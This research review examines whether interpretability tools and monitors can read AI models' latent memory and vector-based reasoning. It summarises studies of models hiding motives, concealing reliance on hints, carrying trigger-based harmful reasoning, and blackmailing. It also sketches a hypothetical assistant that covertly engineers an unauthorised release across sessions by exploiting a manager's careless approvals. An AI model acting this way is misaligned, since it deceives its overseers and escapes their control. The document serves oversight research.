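Oracles answer even when they have little evidence, which is a more serious problem for an overseer. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty and found that they often guessed wrong. The question can also suggest an answer. If Dana's manager asks "Which drug is Dana allergic to?", an oracle could guess "penicillin", just as a decoder could. Asking about several drugs, including some that nobody mentioned, would help expose such guesses.

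### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle, like a probe, depends on somebody thinking of the right question. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that needs no questions and no labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word's embedding and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

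activation h → verbalizer → description → reconstructor → rebuilt activation ĥ

Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor never sees h, so anything that helps it has to pass through the description. The researchers report its success as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

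Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the fraction would be 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. They therefore used a warm start, first cutting off texts at random points and recording the activation at the last token. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, then summarized each text by listing the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

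The next stage used no summaries. The reconstructor was trained directly to reduce its error, but the verbalizer learned by reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. In the version for open models, the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of the same activation, and training made those that led to better reconstructions more likely. By the end, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

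The unexplained 20 to 40% of the variation could include something important, such as Dana's allergy. In the J-lens experiments, a small share of the variation had most of the effect on what a model named.

The loss also doesn't require the description to be in English, so two models trained together could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers added a penalty for drifting from the warm start's style, then checked for a code by rewording the descriptions, much as one can with written notes. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

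### What the descriptions helped researchers find

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the description of its activation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They added the difference Δ to the model's real activation, with α setting the strength:

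new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

About half of the attempts worked, with the new line ending in "mouse" or "house". Others produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit shows that the description had captured something that affected the rhyme. It also suggests a way to correct a memory by editing a sentence instead of guessing which numbers to change. But a method that works about half the time on a rhyme would be far too unreliable for correcting a memory of a drug allergy. Replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently on the smaller Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

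In a second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and nobody could explain why. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the only obvious clue, appeared in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". With the descriptions as a lead, they suspected that the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. The evidence came later, when they found such pairs in the data.

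Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used an auditing benchmark to measure how often leads from these descriptions help an AI agent. The agent examined a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model added chocolate to recipes, for example, and the agent had to discover the motive behind such habits. With the descriptions but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

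This is an improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. When the agent could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, it did well by searching alone, and the descriptions added nothing. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained some information from those documents, which may have shaped its descriptions of the activations. This matters little to an auditor looking for a model's hidden motive, but Dana's manager needs to know whether a fact comes from her memory or from the verbalizer.

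### Right theme, wrong detail

The descriptions often contain made-up details. In the couplet experiment, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model, Haiku 4.5, to extract the claims that could be checked against the text and judge whether each was true. They report that a substantial share of the claims were false, and that this share stayed roughly the same throughout training.

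Most false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading for themes and repeated points, and confirming anything important by another method.

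Both pieces of advice are hard to apply to a memory. The theme of Dana's note might be a colleague's health and working preferences, but her manager needs to know that the drug is penicillin and the day is Friday. Repetition helps with ordinary text because neighbouring activations come from almost the same context, but Dana's four memory vectors may hold different facts. A true fact stored in only one of them would appear once, just as a confabulation might.

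Descriptions can also leave things out. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. This suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's responses, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the written statement didn't include it. If a description of Dana's memory doesn't include an allergy, her manager can't conclude that the memory contains none.

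Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce confabulation. They built autoencoders for Qwen3-8B and, for the last 50 of 550 rounds of training, added a reward from a language model that checked each description against the source text, adding to the reward for true claims and subtracting for false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and most other abilities didn't suffer. But when the researchers used this kind of reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. It would write about a "university setting" instead of naming a university. For Dana, the equivalent would be "a medical preference", which is true but doesn't tell the reader which drug she needs to avoid.

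### What a good reconstruction proves

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, even when they are wrong about what it does. They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector.

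However, editing such claims changes what models do. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers told Opus 4.6 in the prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit didn't involve the word "odd", so the researchers think the description had captured what the model believed about the reward.

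Šekrst and Geld accept the result but interpret it more cautiously. The added vector may work like a new instruction in the prompt. If so, the result shows that the activation affects the model's choice, but not that the activation is a belief. They also note that the evidence comes from changing the model and watching its output, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right, and it means an overseer should trust a description to the extent that such interventions support it. The odd-number experiment is also fragile, because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

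The same disagreement applies to a prominent use of the tool. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed signs of Claude recognising a test on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became more common when researchers pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test", and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that encoded only that a prompt looks artificial would change in the same way. Anthropic's researchers claim only that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion, not that 26% is the true rate.

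For a memory, the overseer's main question is usually what the vectors contain, not what purpose they serve. Identifying the content correctly might therefore seem to be enough. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether it is, using one published autoencoder for the model Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor served as the judge. It turned each candidate description into a vector, and the candidate whose vector lay closer in direction to the real activation won:

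score of a description = cos(reconstructor(description), h)

When the competing descriptions came from other conversations, the true one won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in the true description, for example turning a question about trademark rules into one about copyright. Against these altered descriptions, the true one won 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with chance.

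The reconstructed vectors typically pointed 22 degrees away from the real activation. Making one claim in the description false increased that error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. By this measure, the true paraphrase was worse than the description with a false claim.

The test covers only one small autoencoder, and its false claims were another model's edits, not the verbalizer's own confabulations. It also treats the original descriptions as true, although some probably contained errors. More importantly, it measures how well the reconstructor can distinguish true descriptions from false ones, not how often the verbalizer gets details right. A verbalizer could name penicillin correctly every time even if its reconstructor could hardly distinguish penicillin from ibuprofen.

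After the warm start, the reconstructor's score is the main influence on the descriptions. If that score hardly changes when a detail is wrong, training will do little to correct the detail. This would fit Anthropic's observation that the rate of confabulation stayed flat. Anthropic's researchers found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, and the effect was noisy. Denamganaï suggests adding a comparison between true and false descriptions to the training. Like the reward for accurate claims that Bazzani and Mossing used, this would require someone to know which descriptions are true.

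### More training doesn't always help

Bazzani and Mossing also tested what an auditor can learn from the descriptions. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to guess an author's age, historical period or native language from texts that don't state them. It guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the texts, under almost all of the 32 ways of asking. So the descriptions can bring out information that a model has but doesn't report. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the texts alone. If the source of a memory still exists, giving that source to a stronger model may be more useful than translating the vectors.

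In a second test, the researchers checked whether the descriptions could show why a model had made a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If it chose the wrong answer, either the mark had misled it or it would have made the same mistake anyway. The researchers also ran the question without the mark to find out which. The descriptions became better at distinguishing the two cases during the first 100 rounds of training, but not after that, and none of the improved designs helped much. The researchers think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. The deletion test would be a better way for an overseer to find out whether Dana's Friday rule makes a difference.

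Other abilities declined after the first 100 rounds of training. The descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had solved silently, and less useful for dating a text, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces some information that auditors want with information that is more useful for rebuilding the vector. A developer who chose the version with the best reconstruction score could therefore end up with a less useful translator.

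### A translator with a blind spot

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a case where training a translator on the exact model it would have to read made the translator worse. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying the word. They then trained activation oracles on the activations of different copies and asked the oracles to name the secret words. The figures are for copies that were trained only on the word game and gave hints willingly.

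| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Exact word named | Word or a close associate named |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at finding "leaf" but often still found "moon", even in a model that was hiding both words. A probe could still detect the secret word inside the oracle, even though the oracle didn't output it. When the researchers removed the effects of the oracle's training from some of its middle layers, the right word became more likely again.

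Perhaps "leaf" was present in all of the training activations and so never helped the oracle distinguish one answer from another. If so, the same could happen with stored memory. If a company trained a translator on its own assistants' memories, and every memory contained the rule against Friday releases, the translator might learn to describe everything except that rule. The original model's oracle read the secrets best, which suggests, as a precaution, using at least one translator trained on more varied data.

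Bersia and Gaintseva studied one base model and five words, and they found smaller differences for models that had learned to refuse requests for the secret. The experiment doesn't show how common blind spots are, but it does show that a developer can't assume a translator will report something just because the vectors, or even the translator's own activations, contain it.

### From activations to stored memory

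None of these experiments gave a verbalizer a stored memory vector, so they don't show how well the tools would work on Dana's memory. But verbalizers can handle some unfamiliar input. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracles the difference between two models' activations, a kind of input absent from their training, and the answers were about as useful to an auditing agent as an existing method built for that purpose. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over stretches of up to 256 tokens. The descriptions could still reveal that a model had invented a result, because signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage, but they left out a secret word that showed up mainly at one token. An averaged memory could lose a detail like "penicillin" in the same way.

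Memory vectors differ from these inputs in several ways. They usually enter a model before its first layer, while most verbalizers are trained on vectors from much later layers. A few memory vectors may also store one fact together, but a standard natural language autoencoder describes one vector at a time. The length of a memory vector might also carry information, which both kinds of verbalizer discard when they rescale their inputs.

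A description can also be too short to repeat everything in a memory word for word. Anthropic's descriptions are under 500 tokens long, but Tarasov and colleagues could store more than 1,400 tokens of text in a single vector. Translating Memorilla's 16 vectors at 500 tokens each would take 8,000 tokens, and the system makes a new set of vectors for every question.

*ElasticMem* is the easiest system to start with, because a verbalizer for the right layer might be able to describe its stored activations without new training. But even an accurate description of those activations could be wrong about the converted vectors that the model receives. For other systems, an overseer could translate the activations at the memory's positions a few layers into the model, as suggested for the J-lens. The translator would then receive vectors from a familiar layer, although they would come from unusual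 input.

Developers could also train a verbalizer directly on memory vectors. Bazzani and Mossing tried a design that takes 12 neighbouring activations at once, and it could be adapted to take all four of Dana's vectors. Its descriptions copied an average of 11 consecutive words or word fragments from the source text, compared with about three for the standard design. The researchers saw this as a possible weakness, because copied text can help the reconstructor without explaining anything. Accurate copying would be an advantage for someone who wants to read a memory made from text.

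A test of any of these methods should begin with notes whose content the researchers know. They would encode thousands of notes, train the translator on some of them, and use the rest to check whether it reads the vectors or guesses:

| Change to the test memory | Result if the translator reads the vectors | Result if it guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "penicillin" with a rare drug before encoding | Names the rare drug | Still says "penicillin" |
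| Leave out the Friday rule | Doesn't mention the rule | Mentions it anyway |
| Replace "prefers email" with "never wants email" | Reverses the preference | Reports an interest in email both times |
| Use random vectors of the same length | Reports nothing recognisable | Writes a plausible note about a user |

The researchers would count missing facts and false ones separately. To look for blind spots, they could put one rule into every memory used for training and check whether the translator ever reports it. Before crediting the translator, they should also compare it with two simpler methods. One is to train a decoder to restore the original note, and the other is to load the memory into the assistant and ask what it knows about Dana. If the assistant answers just as well, a translator is worth the effort mainly where people have reason to doubt the assistant's honesty.

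Even a translator that passed all these checks might describe facts that the assistant never uses. To test for this, the researchers would need a version of the rhyme experiment. They would change "email" to "the phone" in the description, reconstruct the vectors, and give the edited memory to the assistant. The assistant should then call Dana, still know about penicillin, and still hold back releases on Fridays.

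Memories with no source text, like those of the TextWorld agent, would be harder to test because researchers would have no text to check the translator's descriptions against. Training could still continue on such memories after initial training on ordinary notes, since the reconstruction loss needs only vectors. To test the descriptions, researchers could design games where success depends on remembering one thing they have chosen, such as which door is locked. If the description named that door, and editing it to name another door changed the agent's route, that would be evidence that the translator can read a memory that was never written down.

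## Is a model harder to monitor when its intermediate content is not text?

The closest controlled comparisons are about reasoning or text generation, not memory kept between sessions. Researchers train one model to reason in words and another to reason in vectors, then check whether a monitor, usually another model or a probe, can detect a chosen behaviour equally well in both. The vectors in these experiments last only until the model has answered. But they enter the model where a word's embedding would go, as memory vectors do, so the results give a rough idea of what to expect from latent memory.

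### Reasoning in six vectors

A model normally writes a token, then takes that token's embedding as its next input. COCONUT, the method introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), instead uses the model's last activation as the next input, without writing a token. After a fixed number of these steps, the model writes its answer.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one model on two tasks at once. As a teacher, it learns to write out the correct reasoning and the answer. As a student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. Both versions write "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's activations at the colon towards the teacher's, which reflect the written reasoning:

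loss = α × (errors in the written reasoning and answer) + β × (errors in the answer after the vectors) + γ × (difference between the activations at the colon)

Llama-3.2-1B solved 55.6% of a set of school maths problems with CODI, 61.6% when it reasoned in words, and 30.9% when it answered immediately.

This loss doesn't specify what each vector should hold. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a decoder that has to write step k of the reasoning from vector k alone. Wei and colleagues wanted to stop training from collapsing. In their tests with five vectors, COCONUT's accuracy fell as low as 12.5%, and the vectors became nearly identical, holding numbers but almost no plus or minus signs. The finished model can answer without the decoder, but an overseer can keep the decoder to turn the vectors into text.

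### A hint and its effect

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B: one that answers immediately, one that reasons in words, and the CODI and SIM-CoT versions. They asked each model every question with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think." They labelled a case as reliance on the hint if the model gave the hinted answer only when shown the hint. The monitor saw only the run with the hint.

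The hint was always correct. If it had been wrong, a monitor could have detected reliance just by checking whether the answer matched the hint, because a model would rarely have given that wrong answer without the hint.

At first, some models hardly followed the hints. Giving CODI the correct hint lowered its maths accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore trained all four models further, until they answered over 90% of hinted questions correctly and their accuracy without hints was about the same as before. They saved versions during this training that relied on hints at different rates.

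The monitors had three kinds of access. A language model trained as a classifier read the question, the hint and the model's text, and in some tests also a translation of the vectors from the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder. A probe read the activations at the answer. The table shows average scores as AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used earlier), where 0.5 is chance. The researchers trained the monitors on questions like those in GSM8k (maths) and ECQA (common sense), then tested them on two unfamiliar sets, SVAMP and SIQA. The GSM8k and ECQA figures are calculated from the reported scores on unfamiliar questions and the reported changes, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

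| How the model reasons | What the monitor reads | Maths, GSM8k | Maths, SVAMP | Common sense, ECQA | Common sense, SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Not at all | Activations at the answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| In words | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| In words | Activations at the answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
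| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Answer and logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations at the answer | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations at the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

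### Why the task mattered more than the form

On GSM8k, the probe scored 0.90 or 0.91 regardless of how the model reasoned. The kind of question made a much larger difference. A monitor reading written reasoning scored 0.92 on maths questions and only 0.68 on common-sense questions.

Ferreira and colleagues trace this to contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. In one maths problem, the model correctly worked out that 16/20 × 100 = 80 and then answered 60. The answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. Commonsense reasoning can support almost any option, so on commonsense questions there were contradictions in only 26% of the cases where the model relied on the hint, and in 7% of the others. When they replaced the reasoning in the hint-driven commonsense cases with reasoning from a random question, the monitor's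 score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Translating the vectors with the logit lens raised the maths score from 0.81 to 0.89, close to the score for written reasoning, but didn't help with common sense. SIM-CoT's decoder helped less, although its training was meant to tie each vector to one written step. When asked where the United States keeps its gold reserve, the model correctly chose Fort Knox, but the decoder produced "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" three times and then three variations of it.

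The probe probably did well because it was applied at the answer, where the model can attend to the question, the hint and any reasoning, whether in words or vectors. The probe scored just as well on the model that didn't reason, so it can't have depended on reading the reasoning.

Because the hint is always correct, a model is labelled as relying on it only for questions it would otherwise get wrong. A less encouraging explanation is therefore that a monitor could score well by identifying which questions are too hard for the model. This might be how a monitor given only a question, a hint and an answer without reasoning reached 0.87 on maths. Training another monitor on the questions alone would show how much of each score comes from difficulty.

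A probe on the six vectors is the closest equivalent to a memory monitor, because an overseer would want to inspect a memory before the assistant acts on it. On maths, the probe did better than a monitor that read the translated vectors, but for written reasoning, a text monitor mostly did better than a probe. Both kinds of monitor generally scored lower on common sense.

### How far the result carries

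Ferreira and colleagues needed labelled examples to train and select their probes. They had 1,500 for maths and about 1,100 for common sense, and could label each one because they controlled the hint. An overseer who doesn't suspect a behaviour has no such examples. On written reasoning, an off-the-shelf language model told what to look for scored 0.88 on maths and 0.67 on common sense, almost as high as the trained monitor. The researchers didn't try this untrained monitor on translated vectors, so their evidence that vectors are about as easy to monitor as words applies only to overseers with labelled examples.

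Monitoring latent reasoning also transferred worse to unfamiliar commonsense questions. The probe's score fell by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, compared with 0.05 for the model that reasoned in words. The SIM-CoT probe scored 0.53, hardly better than chance.

Six vectors are very few, and the models may not need them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, stopped the reasoning early and found that COCONUT and CODI almost always gave the same answers on two logic tests without any reasoning vectors. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) similarly found that disturbing COCONUT's vectors had little effect, while disturbing written steps had a large one. If the vectors don't affect the answers, a monitor loses nothing by being unable to read them. A test of vector memory would first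 have to show that the assistant needs it.

On maths, the models did need the vectors, and the vectors were often readable. When a model answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution among the logit lens's words 65% to 93% of the time, counting numbers from the question as well. Solutions to other problems turned up at most 8% of the time. To check individual steps, they changed a number in the question and looked for the matching change in the translated result, much like swapping penicillin for a rare drug in Dana's note. But they warn that the vectors may be readable only because CODI and COCONUT learned from written solutions. The TextWorld agent's memory vectors were not trained that way.

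The hint was also unusually visible. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested seven frontier models that reason in words. When the influence was explicit, a monitor caught 60–94% of the resulting changes in behaviour. When the same influence was implicit, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four settings. A memory could easily influence an assistant implicitly, for instance by making Dana's requests seem less urgent without any instruction to delay them. Text monitors would then also miss more than the hint experiment suggests.

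### A hidden state behind a harmless answer

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) studied a more worrying case, in which a model reasons towards harm but gives a harmless answer. Ramjee trained a COCONUT-style version of GPT-2, with only 124 million parameters, on everyday moral situations and added two trigger tokens, T and O. T was meant to start immoral reasoning, which the model was supposed to act on only if O was also present. The model's answers were moral 94.2% of the time with neither trigger, 91.7% with T alone, and 12.4% with both.

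Ramjee then trained probes on the six reasoning vectors to distinguish T and O together from O alone, where the answers differ, and tested whether the same probes could distinguish T alone from no trigger, where the answers look alike. In this test, the AUROC fell steadily from 0.951 at the first vector to 0.651 at the sixth, while accuracy fell from 89.4% to 58.3%. (The paper's text gives accuracy as above 88% for all six, but its results show this only for the training comparison.) If stored memory behaves similarly, an overseer who checks only the last vector could miss the signal.

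Ramjee concludes that the model plans harm early and then suppresses it. However, both experiments compared inputs containing the token T with inputs that lacked it, so the probes may only have detected traces of the token. Adding a meaningless token that doesn't change the model's behaviour would help separate the two explanations. Other differences may be harder to find, as *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) reports that correct and incorrect reasoning look almost the same in COCONUT's vectors.

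### Removing what people can't read

DiffusionGemma, a much larger model from Google DeepMind, writes by revision. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them together in up to 48 steps. From one step to the next, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position:

vector = sum over all tokens x of (probability of x) × E(x)

This makes the vector a weighted mixture of word embeddings. For example, it might be mostly "eight" with some "nine".

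*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates the model's opaque serial depth, which is the longest run of computation without a point where people can read the content. DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the corresponding model that writes one token at a time, if its intermediate vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

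To find out which figure applies, the researchers kept only the eight most probable tokens in each mixture, or only those with a probability above 3%, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Either way, the model scored as well as before on coding, maths and science tests. With the 3% limit, over 85% of the tokens kept matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text, even in the earliest steps. With the top eight, many did not, especially in late steps, when one token already had nearly all the probability and the other seven were mostly noise.

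This is stronger evidence than a plausible translation, because the researchers removed nearly everything outside a short list of words and the model still worked. The exact probabilities could still carry information that the words don't show. The final text can also omit steps. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence while writing "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it.

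Monitors reading the finished responses did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. But these responses covered many blocks, and only ordinary text passes from one block to the next, so Engels and colleagues may have missed problems within a single block. They also warn that the results depend on the model's training and on its design, which keeps the vectors close to word embeddings.

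An overseer could try the same restriction on stored memory by replacing each memory vector with a mixture of a few word embeddings and rerunning the assistant. If the assistant still handles Dana's requests correctly, the words probably capture most of what it needs. If it fails, a word list leaves out something the assistant uses. Failure seems more likely than with DiffusionGemma because memory vectors can lie far from any mixture of word embeddings.

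### More hidden computation behind ordinary text

Looped models still reason in words, but pass each token through the same layers several times before writing the next one. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether more loops make the written reasoning less informative. They gave ByteDance's Ouro-1.4B-Thinking the correct answer as a user's guess and told it to conceal that it had used the guess. The monitorability score compares how often a monitor noticed that the model had used the guess with a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the guess caused. With eight loops instead of the usual four, the score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering.

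The other five tasks showed no similar decline, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The results for more loops still suggest a risk for assistants that combine written notes with latent memory. The notes might remain readable but contain less and less information about why the assistant acts as it does.

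### A direct test on memory

To test whether the format affects monitoring, an experiment would give copies of one assistant the same information as text and as vectors, then compare how well monitors do. Such experiments can easily change more than the format by accident. In *ReplayLens* (2026), a compressed memory covered all 32 past observations, while the memory it was compared with kept 16 and retrieved eight. The researchers acknowledge that this changes both the representation and the information retained. *ElasticMem* compares text and vector memories on the same tasks, but it measures the assistant's success, not how well anyone can monitor it.

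The simplest way to give the text and vector memories the same information is to write the notes first and then encode them as vectors. Another copy of the assistant could make its vectors directly from the original conversations, to show what changes when the memory can include information missing from the notes.

| What to keep the same | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Base model and amount of training | The better-trained assistant may seem easier or harder to monitor |
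| Source notes and retrieved items | One memory may simply contain more |
| Success on tasks that require memory | An assistant may ignore a memory that looks easy to monitor |
| Planted behaviours and how often they occur | One monitor may have easier cases to find |
| Labelled examples and time for each monitor | A well-trained probe may be competing with an untrained reader |

Vectors save input positions but not storage, so the researchers could run the comparison once with equal numbers of positions and once with equal storage.

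Researchers comparing text and vectors should also test the stored memory separately from the assistant's answers. *MEMAUDIT* (2026) does this for written memory, because a wrong answer may mean that the system stored the wrong thing, failed to retrieve the right one, or ignored it. For *MemAudit*, a separate benchmark with almost the same name, Yu and Wang (2026) created 50 simulated users with 31 hidden characteristics each and measured how many of these could be recovered from the memory. Across five memory systems, they found that helping a user well and storing a memory that reveals these characteristics were distinct abilities. A comparison of text and vectors could use the same kind of users and count both the facts that a reader recovers and the false ones the reader reports.

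To test monitoring as well, the researchers could add an entry to some memories that makes the assistant put Dana's requests last. They could rerun each task with the entry deleted to see whether it had changed the order. Each monitor would see only one run, as in the hint experiment, and the tasks should be equally hard whether or not the entry affects the order. The researchers could give the monitors between zero and a thousand labelled examples, and test them on planted behaviours that none of those examples included.

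## Why would unreadable memory matter for oversight?

Without a controlled comparison of text and latent memory, the concern about unreadable memory rests mostly on an argument about how models compute. In a long plan, later steps build on the results of earlier ones. With text memory, a model has to put any results it keeps from one session to the next into words, where people can check them. Latent memory keeps those results as vectors instead, so people can no longer check them by reading them.

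### A plan spread over several sessions

In one forward pass, a single run through its layers, a model does a huge amount of computation in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence, because each layer has to wait for the one before it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a result from the theory of computation that suggests why this limit matters. If widely believed conjectures hold, some problems that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently can't be solved in a few sequential steps by any computation of reasonable size. One of them is planning a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. The result describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so we can't use it to work out how long a plan a particular model can make in one pass.

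A model can compute only a limited number of steps in one pass, but it can get past this limit by writing out intermediate results. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can continue from there. Memory similarly lets a model continue from results it saved in an earlier session.

Suppose Dana's assistant starts working towards releasing software without anyone's approval, although nobody asked it to. In one session it finds out which manager signs permission requests. In another it notices that on Friday afternoons he approves them without reading them. Weeks later it writes a request that looks routine and sends it on a Friday afternoon. If only a text file survives between sessions, the assistant has to write its earlier findings in that file to build on them. With memory vectors, it could carry them from session to session without ever putting them into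 words, and an overseer might see only the request.

Sheffield and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accept that models can do some harmful things without much hidden reasoning. They are concerned with more serious plans, such as an AI running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company that built it. They argue that a model can consider many strategies in parallel, but at some point it has to develop one and revise it.

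Text memory makes a long plan harder to hide, but not impossible. The assistant could leave its findings outside its memory, for example in a comment in the company's code. It could also work out the same plan again each time, if the circumstances that suggested it haven't changed. And a note usually records a result without the reasoning behind it, so "Send permission requests on Friday afternoon" could look like ordinary office knowledge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that any readable step shows only part of the state of a computation and doesn't explain the whole.

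Readable memory also helps people check what an agent has done. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) argues that people won't be able to watch everything agents do, so overseers will have to rely on agents to remember and report their own actions. People could still question an assistant with latent memory, but they couldn't check its answers by reading its memory.

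### Counting the steps that people can't read

Opaque serial depth measures how much sequential computation a model can do where people can't read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model as a circuit of small operations, each taking at most two numbers as input. The depth is the length of the longest chain of operations from input to output, and operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps: four sums of two numbers, then two sums of those results, then one final sum. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

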